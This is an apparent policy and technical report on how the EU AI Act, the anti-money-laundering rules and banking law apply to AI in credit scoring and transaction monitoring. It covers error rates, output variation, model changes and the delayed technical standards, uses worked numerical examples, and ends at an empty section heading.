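The vendor could truthfully advertise 60% fewer false alarms and closures that are 99.3% correct, but it might also have to admit that the tool discards one in twenty of the launderers the bank had already found. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how analysts use the time saved. With half as many files to review, they might recognise more of the remaining 760 launderers.

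The bank would struggle to find the 40 errors. If an analyst rechecks 300 of the 6,000 closed alerts, the sample will contain two launderers on average, but there is a 13% chance that it contains none. The analyst may also fail to recognise any it does contain. A bank should therefore recheck a larger sample at first, and ask the vendor how many true cases the system loses as well as how many false alarms it removes.

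Banks also search for adverse news, meaning reports that link a customer to crime. A keyword search for a common name and the word "fraud" can return hundreds of articles about other people. A language-model agent can write its own searches, open the articles, compare the ages and places they mention with the customer's details, and draft a summary for the analyst.

The agent has to decide whether the news article is about this customer, and then what it alleges. Article 76(3) requires a bank that processes data on criminal offences to have procedures for distinguishing allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions, with regard to the presumption of innocence. A summary that calls the café owner "linked to fraud" does not make this distinction if the article reported an investigation that prosecutors later dropped. The agent should record the stage of the case, the date and the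 passage it relied on, and search for a later acquittal.

A good test would therefore include the difficult cases where important errors arise, such as distinguishing two people with the same name in the same city, or a defendant from the witness who reported the crime. Even a crude tool may separate convicted money launderers from university professors. The bank should also keep the articles as the agent saw them, since a newspaper may correct or delete a story before the customer complains.

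### A shared score for laundering and credit

The AI Act and the AMLR apply together when a bank uses the same score to detect money laundering and to make lending decisions. Suppose the café owner asks for a €2,000 overdraft on a personal account. The owner's shared customer score, described earlier, is 64, above the bank's limit of 60 for overdrafts. Missed payments and existing debts account for 41 points, and the pattern of cash deposits accounts for the other 23.

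The score is high-risk because credit is one of its purposes, so from December 2027 the vendor would have to meet the AI Act's duties for providers and the bank those for deployers. Meeting these duties would not make the score lawful. Article 76(4) of the AMLR prohibits processing personal data "on the basis of this Regulation" for commercial purposes. Overdrafts are a commercial product, so if the 23 points come from monitoring that the bank carries out only because the AMLR requires it, using them to refuse an overdraft is very probably prohibited. Conversely, under Article 76(5), an automated anti-money-laundering decision may not rely on the information on missed payments if the bank obtained it for lending and not through customer due diligence.

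The score also makes the refusal hard to explain honestly. Consumer credit law entitles the owner to know why the bank refused the overdraft, which was that cash deposits added 23 points to the score. If the bank is assessing those deposits for suspicion, giving that reason could reveal the assessment. Citing only the missed payments would be false, because they added 41 points and the bank would have accepted a score of 41.

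The bank has to separate the two functions, and giving each its own threshold is not enough.

| Part | Credit side | Anti-money-laundering side |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Income, debts and repayment history | Due diligence data, including monitored transactions |
| Model and output | Probability of default | Laundering risk rating |
| Log | Inputs and result, open to complaint handlers | Alerts and assessments, closed to lending staff |
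| Reviewer | Loan officer | Compliance analyst |
| Explanation | Reasons for the credit decision | Reasons for account decisions, without mention of any report |

The anti-money-laundering and credit systems can use some of the same raw data. The bank needs the owner's account history to run the account and may, within data protection law, use it to estimate income for a loan. It may not pass the suspicion it derived from that history to the credit model. Engineers should also check whether the suspicion could reach the model indirectly, such as through a field that marks the account as "under review".

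With separation, the bank can still refuse to lend to someone it suspects of laundering. Its compliance staff can restrict or end the relationship under the AMLR, with a person involved where Article 76(5) requires one. The owner then faces a decision that someone made for the right purpose instead of an unexplained 23 points, and only the credit-scoring system remains high-risk.

### Whether to apply the high-risk duties voluntarily

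Article 95 of the AI Act encourages codes of conduct under which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. A bank that already has to produce logs and test reports for credit scoring could extend them to transaction monitoring at moderate cost. It would also be better prepared if the Commission added decisions about bank account access to Annex III.

Testing error rates by customer group would be the most valuable duty to adopt. Suppose 100,000 of the bank's million customers regularly send money to relatives abroad, and 4,000 of the 9,990 innocent customers its system flags are among them. The system then wrongly flags about 4% of this group but only 0.7% of everyone else. A bank can estimate these rates from the alerts its analysts clear. Article 76 does not expressly require this calculation, but it prohibits biased and discriminatory outcomes based on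 sensitive data, and a bank cannot know whether it complies without checking these rates.

Automatic logs and tests of human review are also worth adopting, for the same reasons as in lending. A fundamental rights assessment would suit a tool that recommends closing accounts, because the bank would have to consider in advance who might lose access to payments and how they could complain.

Other high-risk duties would do harm here. Public registration with instructions for use could help launderers stay just below the thresholds. Explaining each alert would break the disclosure ban. The duties could also create false comfort, because a bank could advertise that its monitoring "meets the AI Act's high-risk standard" when no authority must check this. Banks would also spend money on documentation that they could spend on analysts, who are probably the better investment when the system is a simple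 rule that queues cases for a person.

The case for voluntarily adopting the Act's documentation, logging and human review duties is strongest for software that rates customers for refusal or account closure. A bank that uses such software could start by having someone outside the compliance department reconstruct 50 of last year's decisions to close accounts and count how many rested on a fact that the customer could have corrected if asked.

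## How much variation in a system's output is acceptable

Retraining a model can raise Marta's estimated probability of default from 4.7% to 5.2% and lead the bank to refuse her loan, although nothing about her has changed. Article 15 of the AI Act is the first place a bank would check whether such a shift is acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no deadline. The July 2026 amendments left the article unchanged.

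The words "in those respects" limit what a bank has to keep constant. If a model ranks borrowers as well next year as it does now, its accuracy is consistent by that measure, even if it approves different people. The duty to be as resilient "as possible" comes closer to protecting an individual applicant, but it sets no level that anyone can test a system against. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier research had mostly neglected.

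Part of the difficulty is that people use "variation" for four different things, and each needs its own measure.

| What varies | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same file goes through the same system twice | Share of files with different decisions |
| Model versions | The bank retrains its scorecard | Flip rate, the share of applicants whose decision changes |
| Time | Different people apply, or the economy changes | Population stability index; predicted against actual defaults |
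| Choice of model | Two equally accurate models disagree | Ambiguity and discrepancy |

The four kinds of variation should not share a single tolerance. A scorecard should give the same output each time it is run on the same data, but there is little point in retraining a model if no decisions change.

### The same file, run twice

A scorecard adds up the same weights every time, so Marta gets 4.7% however often the bank runs it. Gradient-boosted trees are equally repeatable once trained. Variation between runs mainly affects language models, such as the one the bank used to work out Marta's loan repayments from her account statements.

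A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks the next piece of text. At zero, the model always picks the most likely piece. Even then, its answers to the same prompt can differ, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly changes how numbers are rounded. If two pieces are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and everything that follows may change.

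Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. They then tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about American banks' annual reports, turning questions into database queries, and writing short client messages in a fixed format. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for 480 runs in all, and counted how often the text was identical. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for Mistral Medium, where it is the version number.

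| Model | Questions, temperature 0 | Queries, temperature 0 | Messages, temperature 0 | Questions, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco's results support the conclusion that a bank has to test repeatability for each model and task. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that banks should use the small models for regulated work and that the largest is unsuitable whatever its settings. Only one model had 120 billion parameters, and the five also differed in maker and design, so size may not be the cause of the largest model's inconsistency. The paper calls that inconsistency a property of the model's architecture, but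 it also describes the work at Thinking Machines Lab as evidence that engineers can make such models repeatable. On database queries, the largest model was more consistent at temperature 0.2 (31.3%) than at zero, which suggests that chance or the server played a part.

Sixteen runs are also too few to establish perfect consistency, because by the paper's confidence intervals, a model that scored 100% could have a true rate as low as 80.6%. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models in their top class. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and banks can now choose from much stronger ones.

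### Do regulators demand identical outputs?

The study states that regulators want proof that repeated runs give identical results, but it cites no rule for this. It maps its controls to guidance from international and American financial bodies, not to the AI Act. One phrase it quotes, from the Financial Stability Board, is "consistent and traceable decision-making". Two letters that word the same decision differently can still meet that standard.

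The AI Act does not require identical outputs either. Article 15 requires consistent performance, and a bank can meet its logging duty by keeping the model's original answer, without reproducing it. If the model reports Marta's repayments as "30%" in one run and "30 per cent" in the next, the study's strictest measure counts a difference, but it does not affect any applicant.

A different figure can change the decision. Suppose the language model reads the statements correctly in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth counts the transfer to Marta's sister as a loan repayment. Her risk is then 4.7% nine times and 5.3% once, so she has a one-in-ten chance of a refusal that her finances don't justify. The bank would find it hard to defend this as "resilient" to inconsistencies, and could not honestly explain the refusal under consumer credit law. Repeatability alone is not enough, however, because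 a model that made the same mistake in all ten runs would be perfectly repeatable. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measure repeatability and not correctness.

Lenders should therefore count changed decisions instead of changed text. A bank could run 1,000 old files ten times each and report the share of files on which the runs disagree. Fewer runs would miss too many of those files. Two runs of Marta's file would agree 82% of the time, and even ten would all agree 35% of the time.

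The study also suggests running important cases several times and acting only if the results match. With three runs, and assuming the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly refusing Marta falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. The runs would disagree 27% of the time, and her file would then go to a loan officer. This extra review is reasonable if few files are this unstable.

The study allows numerical outputs to vary by 5%, a tolerance it takes from accounting, where auditors often treat a smaller misstatement as immaterial. This tolerance suits a profit-and-loss total but not a credit score, because a lender's decision depends on a cut-off. If the cut-off is a risk of 5%, an applicant whose risk rises by 5%, from 4.8% to 5.04%, loses the loan, while one whose risk doubles from 1% to 2% still gets it.

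### A new version of the model

To measure the effect of retraining, a bank can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 applications.

| | New version approves | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approves | 6,700 | 300 |
| Old version refuses | 300 | 2,700 |

Both versions approve 7,000 of 10,000 people, so a report that gives only the approval rate shows 70% before and after. But 300 people lose their approval and 300 others gain one, which makes the flip rate 600 out of 10,000, or 6%.

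Whether 6% is too high depends on why the decisions changed. If the new version is better at telling good borrowers from bad ones, most of the changes correct earlier mistakes. The bank can check this for people it lent to but not for people it refused, so a new version may repeat the old one's errors. Article 15 requires providers to guard against such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release, but it is less clear whether this covers a model that engineers retrain once a year.

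Some decisions also flip by chance. The bank can train two models on different random samples of loans from the same years and compare their decisions. If the models disagree on 4% of applicants, much of the 6% probably comes from random sampling rather than changes in borrowers. A larger training sample would reduce this noise.

The total can also hide a shift between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are newcomers to the country.

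| | Lose approval | Gain approval | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (1,000) | 120 | 20 | −100 |
| Long-term residents (9,000) | 180 | 280 | +100 |
| All | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The approval rate for newcomers falls by ten percentage points while the bank's overall rate stays the same. A limit on the flip rate alone would not distinguish this version from a harmless one, so a bank should report flips by direction and by group.

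### The same model, different applicants

A model can also produce different results because different people apply. Lenders usually track this with the population stability index (PSI). They sort applicants into score bands and compare each band's actual share of applicants today (a) with its expected share (e), set when they developed the model. The index is the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm.

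| Estimated default risk | Expected share | Actual share | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 2% to 5% | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| Above 5% | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.055 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means the bank should look more closely, and above 0.25 means it should consider rebuilding the model. These limits are industry custom and do not come from the AI Act. Here the index is well below 0.1, although the share of applicants under the 5% cut-off has risen from 70% to 75%. For the index to pass 0.25, the shares would have to shift to roughly 42%, 41% and 17%.

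How easily a bank reaches the same limits also depends on how many applications it receives. With ten bands, a small lender that receives 100 applications a month would get an index of about 0.09 by chance alone, while a large bank with 50,000 would get almost zero. The index also doesn't show whether applicants have become safer or riskier, since swapping the expected and actual shares gives 0.055 again.

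The PSI measures changes in who applies, not how accurately the model predicts defaults. In a recession, twice as many people might default even if the same kinds of people apply. The index would then stay at zero while the model became badly wrong. A bank therefore also has to compare predicted with actual defaults in each band, which takes a year for a twelve-month prediction. In the meantime, the PSI is useful as an early warning because the bank can calculate it on the day people apply.

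### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if a bank's data are stable and it releases only one model, its choice of model affects individuals, because another model might have been just as accurate but decided some cases differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Using data on whether offenders commit another crime, it found that such models could conflict widely. This can also happen in lending, because many facts about a borrower carry overlapping information.

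Suppose the bank's analysts also built a second scorecard, which puts more weight on each missed payment (0.90 instead of 0.60) and less on a half-used overdraft (0.40 instead of 0.55). Jonas, another invented applicant, would also spend 30% of his income on repayments. He has never missed a payment, but he has used his whole overdraft and has been in his job for only two years.

| | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
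|---|---|---|
| Marta | 4.7%, approved | 5.5%, refused |
| Jonas | 5.5%, refused | 4.1%, approved |

If people who miss payments also tend to use their overdrafts, both scorecards can rank borrowers equally well overall, even though they are wrong about different people. An auditor who checked only the declared accuracy would pass either scorecard, and neither Marta nor Jonas would learn that their result depended on which one the bank had picked.

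Researchers measure such disagreement in several ways. As *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) explains, discrepancy is the largest share of decisions on which any single competing model conflicts with the most accurate one. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a conflicting result from at least one competitor. Suppose the most accurate model has two competitors. One disagrees with it on 400 of 10,000 applicants and the other on 500, with 200 applicants in both groups. Discrepancy is then 5% and ambiguity is 7%.

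*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends these measures to models that estimate risks, such as credit models. It adds the viable prediction range, which is the span of estimates that the competing models give for one person. With the two scorecards above, Marta's range would be 4.7% to 5.5%. A lender could use this range to decide which files a loan officer should see. The competing models would all approve an applicant with a range of 1% to 2%, but they would disagree about Marta because her range crosses the cut-off.

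All of these measures depend on how much less accurate a competing model can be and still count as equal. Requiring it to match the best model exactly would be too strict, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do just as well or better on new data. If a bank tests a model on 10,000 loans of which 420 defaulted, chance alone could easily move an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.78 by 0.01. A difference between 0.780 and 0.778 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

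*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines another approach, which is to make the models agree. If one model gives a group of borrowers a 3% risk and the other gives it 7%, they cannot both be right on average, and past repayments can show which is further off. An analyst corrects that model for the group and looks for the next disagreement. This works only for groups large enough to measure, so it may settle how to treat borrowers with fully used overdrafts in general, but not what Jonas will do.

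Multiplicity also matters for discrimination. If two models are equally accurate and one refuses far fewer newcomers, a lender will find it hard to justify using the other. Article 15 does not require a provider to look for such alternatives, but a bank that must record its design choices and trade-offs in the technical documentation would be wise to include this search.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

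Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider then needs a new conformity assessment. A shift in the applicant population is not a substantial modification, because the system itself stays the same. The bank still has to notice the shift and keep the model accurate.

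Retraining is a change to the system, so the outcome depends first on what the bank wrote down in advance. A useful plan for Marta's scorecard might read:

- The bank retrains the model every January on the latest five years of loans.
- It keeps logistic regression and the same four facts about each applicant.
- It releases the new version only if the AUC is at least 0.76 and predicted defaults are within 10% of actual defaults, in total and for newcomers.
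- It releases the new version only if no more than 5% of decisions flip.

A version that meets these conditions is a planned change. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A model that engineers retrain once a year may not count as such a system, but its planned changes are also exempt under the general definition.

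The version with a 6% flip rate would breach the bank's own plan, but it would be a substantial modification only if it also affected compliance. The Act does not specify how large that effect has to be. A sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the provider can no longer rely on its earlier assessment, for instance because the accuracy it declared for newcomers no longer holds. A literal reading, under which a fall in the AUC from 0.780 to 0.779 might be enough, is less sensible.

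If a provider's plan is so broad that it covers any change, such as "weights may change as new data require", an authority could object that the provider cannot have assessed changes it never described. Small changes can also add up. If each of ten yearly versions changes 2% of decisions, the last may disagree with the first about a much larger share of applicants. The definition does not specify which earlier version to compare with, so a bank should test each new version against both its predecessor and the one it originally assessed.

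A vendor can change the bank's system without the bank's engineers doing anything, for example by updating the language model that reads account statements. To guard against this, the bank can lock the model version in the contract and test any replacement on a few hundred old statements before switching.

The Commission's AI Office is developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. CERRE stresses that AI systems change often, and that a change can also move a system from one risk class to another.

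### Models already in use on 2 December 2027

When a bank puts a credit model into service before the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies to the model's operators only if its design undergoes "significant changes" on or after the date those duties begin (Article 111(2), as amended in July 2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, but private lenders have no such deadline.

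The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital to the amendments that the exemption covers a type and model of system, not only the individual copy. If a vendor sells its scoring software to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same software to another in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant change after the deadline ends the exemption, and the provider must comply in full.

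Neither the article nor the recital defines "significant", and the wording differs from "substantial modification". The difference matters most for yearly retraining. A bank could argue that a model's design consists of its method and the facts it uses, so new weights do not change the design. The counterargument is that the weights determine whether Marta is approved or refused, and the technical documentation for a new system has to explain them as part of the design. A switch from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees would be significant on either view. An old model also cannot rely on future changes having been planned for in its conformity assessment, because it never had an assessment.

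The exemption gives lenders a reason to release models before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. A scorecard that a bank trained on loans from 2021 to 2026 could still be in use in 2033, when borrowers and the economy may be quite different. Banking law limits this to some extent, because supervisors expect banks to monitor their models and compare predictions with outcomes, but lenders outside banking supervision are less constrained.

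"Operators" includes deployers as well as providers, so on the plain wording a bank using an exempt model would not have to give applicants like Marta the Act's notice or explanation. They would keep their rights under data protection and consumer credit law.

### The numerical limits for capital models

Banking law provides an example of fixed limits on model changes. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A 2014 EU regulation sorts changes to those models by their effect on risk-weighted exposures, the total of a bank's loans after each is weighted for risk. The lower this total, the less capital the bank needs.

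A bank needs its supervisor's approval to change a model if the change reduces the whole group's risk-weighted exposures by at least 1.5%, or the risk-weighted exposures the model covers by at least 15%. *Changes to the IRB approach not considered material* (2014) requires the bank to notify the supervisor two months in advance if the reduction is below those thresholds but at least 5% of the risk-weighted exposures the model covers. Other changes may need approval or advance notice because of their type.

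Suppose the car-loan model covers €2 billion of risk-weighted exposures in a group with €100 billion.

| Effect of the change | Share of the model's exposures | Share of the group's exposures | What the numerical limits require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by €60 million | −3% | −0.06% | Notice afterwards |
| Falls by €120 million | −6% | −0.12% | Two months' notice |
| Falls by €320 million | −16% | −0.32% | Approval |
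| Rises by €320 million | +16% | +0.32% | Notice afterwards |

As the last row shows, a model can suddenly rate everyone as riskier without reaching any of the limits, even though applicants would worry about that change. The limits are meant to catch changes that let a bank hold too little capital, which is what supervisors worry about.

In March 2026 the EBA sent the Commission a draft revision of the rules that keeps these percentages but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. The Commission did not appear to have adopted it by early December. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) explains that the number of approvals had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models. An overly strict limit can therefore keep a worse model in use for longer, which is a risk for the AI Act as well.

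The draft also covers some points that the AI Act leaves open. Retraining counts as a change even if the only reason is new data, but the arrival of new borrowers does not. A bank may not split one change into smaller ones to stay under a limit, although it can phase in a change over more than a year if it tells the supervisor its plan. If it is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the stricter category.

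| Change to the car-loan model | AI Act | EBA draft |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants, same model | Not a modification | Not a change to the model |
| Retraining with new weights | Substantial only if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Advance notice, or approval if the effect is large enough |
| Switch from logistic regression to a neural network | Very likely substantial, unless planned | Approval, whatever the effect on capital |
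| Extension to another type of loan | Substantial if it changes the intended purpose and was unplanned | Approval, unless the bank shows that the model's data represent the new loans |

The retrained scorecard that changed 6% of decisions would not reach any of the percentage thresholds. If the 300 people who gained approval carry about the same estimated risk as the 300 who lost it, the capital requirement hardly changes. The draft does require approval for a change that fundamentally alters how a model ranks borrowers or distributes them across risk classes, which is much closer to what happened to Marta. But the EBA sets no figure for that test, so each bank has to define both the measure and the limit.

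## The unfinished technical standards and who should set the limits

The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements that a provider can test. By early December 2026 it had cited one of their standards, on quality management. The two standards on accuracy and robustness, which matter most for the stability of Marta's score, had become separate projects only in August, and neither appeared to have a draft.

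### The request and the committee

The Commission first sent its request to CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, which experts join through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The Commission's FAQ lists the ten areas it wants covered: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

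When JTC 21 finishes a draft, the national bodies open it to comments in a public enquiry. They normally hold a formal vote on the revised text before CEN and CENELEC publish it. The standard provides a presumption of conformity only if the Commission then reviews and cites it.

The table combines Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's quality portal, with later entries in standards catalogues.

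| Standard | Subject | Article | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent for comment in May; German edition since withdrawn |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | 10 | In development in July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development in July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft sent for comment on 28 May |
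| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft exists; German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German comment period ended on 7 October |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project began on 4 August; no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Project began on 4 August; no draft listed |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft sent for comment on 7 May |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development in July |
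| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in July |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The enquiry dates for logging and cybersecurity come from two catalogue entries, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out in May, but the catalogue page for the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is now labelled "withdrawn", which may mean that a revised draft will follow.

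Lenders can ignore prEN 18281 because it covers systems that interpret images. The international project ISO/IEC 4213 is more relevant to them because it covers measuring performance in classification and regression, the tasks that credit models perform. But it was also unfinished in July, and following it would not give lenders a presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

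Some work on accuracy and robustness predates August. An earlier list from Portail Qualité shows only two parts of prEN 18229, with accuracy and robustness together in the second. JTC 21 has since split the series into five parts and put logging, transparency and human oversight first.

The Commission cited EN 18286 about a year after its October 2025 draft for comment. At that pace, it could cite the logging standard in spring 2027 and the human oversight standard in late summer. The transparency standard would be finished around 2 December 2027, when the duties begin. The standards on accuracy and robustness would very probably miss that date, because their drafts would have to go out for comment now to meet it.

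EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, is the one banks need least, because they can meet most of Article 17 through financial law. It is more useful to a software company that sells scores. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. The contents page of the CEN draft lists a clause on changes to AI systems, so a bank could use the standard to organise the approval of a retrained scorecard. But because it is a management standard, it is unlikely to settle whether a 6% flip rate is too high.

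### Why the standards are late

The standards were originally due on 30 April 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, from late that year, calls them "long-overdue".

One reason is that JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing international standards. In February 2026 the European Commission explained why it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI, as a way to meet Article 17. The standard and the Act have different aims and use the word "risk" differently. In ISO standards, risk usually means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. A bank could manage the risk to its own objectives well, by avoiding bad loans, and still wrongly refuse Marta.

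In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Seven officials now follow JTC 21 as observers, but they may not write the text. The committee works by consensus among people from industry, government, universities and civil society, which takes time when they disagree about something as basic as the meaning of risk.

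### The October 2025 shortcut

From 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry was positive, the standards bodies would skip the formal vote.

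CEN-CENELEC points out that the enquiry stays open to everyone and calls the measure temporary. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, because a few people can usually turn a long list of comments into a coherent text faster than a large committee can.

Skipping the vote is harder to defend. When the vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer group notices that the draft on bias would let a lender pass by checking for bias between men and women but not against newcomers. If the enquiry is positive overall, the standard could be published with that gap. If the Commission then cited it, lenders would get a presumption of conformity based on a text with a known fault. The Commission could refuse to cite it, and Parliament or a member state could formally object afterwards, but either step would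 use up some of the time the shortcut was meant to save.

The choice of "already-active" experts also favours organisations that can afford to be active. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told a seminar of standards officials in January that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Votes belong to the national bodies, and ETUC does not have an expert for each of the 34 member countries. It can give a formal opinion on a draft, but said this right has "limited teeth". ETUC was speaking about standardisation in general, and it receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work. Even so, its account suggests that trade unions and consumer groups depend heavily on the stages that the shortcut shortens.

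The shortcut has not met its target. By early December, CEN and CENELEC appeared to have published only one of the requested standards, EN 18286.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public should know whom the experts work for. It also wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes, and consultants to disclose their clients.

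In the letter opening its inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman quoted the Commission's earlier answer that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes widely. The committee's code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or employer.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission defended the committee's balance by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and a head count does not show who writes the text. The Commission could not check the figures because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

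The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission infers that this interest does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court has not decided whether the interest applies to minutes and lists of participants.

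The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent. She cannot force the Commission to comply, but the request matters for credit scoring because the accuracy and robustness drafts are still at an early stage. If the drafters let lenders choose their own limits, an applicant should be able to find out whether lenders proposed this.

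### Why the standards will probably contain no limit for credit

CEN describes the planned accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector", and the other parts of prEN 18229 have the same scope. The standard therefore has to work for a credit score, a tool that ranks job applicants and a system that marks exams. It can require all three providers to choose a suitable metric, justify a limit and test against it, but it can hardly set the same numerical limit for all three.

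There are good reasons for this approach. A vendor may sell similar software to banks and phone companies, and a provider usually knows its own data better than a committee does. Instructions for choosing a limit also remain useful when lenders adopt a new kind of model.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the choice harder. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A standard that lets a bank choose its own minimum accuracy might not meet these criteria. But a standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, and setting a number for "appropriate" comes close to that. JTC 21 could probably satisfy both criteria by prescribing how a provider measures accuracy and derives its limit, so that two auditors with the same data would reach the same result.

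### Who else could set a limit

Several public bodies could fill the gap for finance, with different legal effects.

| Instrument | Author | Effect for a lender | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications, Article 41 | Commission | Presumption of conformity | Not planned as of February |
| Guidelines, Article 96 | Commission | No presumption, but authorities are likely to follow them | None apparent on the high-risk duties |
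| Banking guidelines | EBA | No presumption under the AI Act | No immediate need, according to the EBA |
| Anti-money-laundering guidelines | AMLA | Apply under anti-money-laundering law only | Published on 2 December |

Common specifications are the strongest of these. The Commission can adopt them if the standards it requested are late or inadequate and it does not expect to cite suitable ones within a reasonable time. These conditions may already be met for the accuracy requirement. A provider that does not follow common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

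The European Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman in February that it was not planning any common specifications. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review, but that if the standards were only late, it could issue guidance. If there is still no accuracy standard in December 2027, a bank could then follow the Commission's guidance, but doing so would not give its system a presumption of conformity with the Act.

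Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements and on how the Act relates to other EU law. By early December it did not appear to have published any on the high-risk duties or their overlap with financial law. The German banks that asked for worked examples from financial practice are therefore still waiting, and each bank has to decide for itself how far its existing model validation counts towards meeting Article 15.

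AMLA is the natural body to set limits for anti-money-laundering tools, because the AI Act's high-risk standards do not apply to them. A minimum detection rate would be impossible to enforce, since no bank knows how many launderers it has missed. AMLA could instead set how many automatically closed alerts a bank must recheck. In the earlier triage example, rechecking about 650 closed alerts instead of 300 would reduce the chance of missing every error from 13% to 1%.

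### The case for limits made for finance

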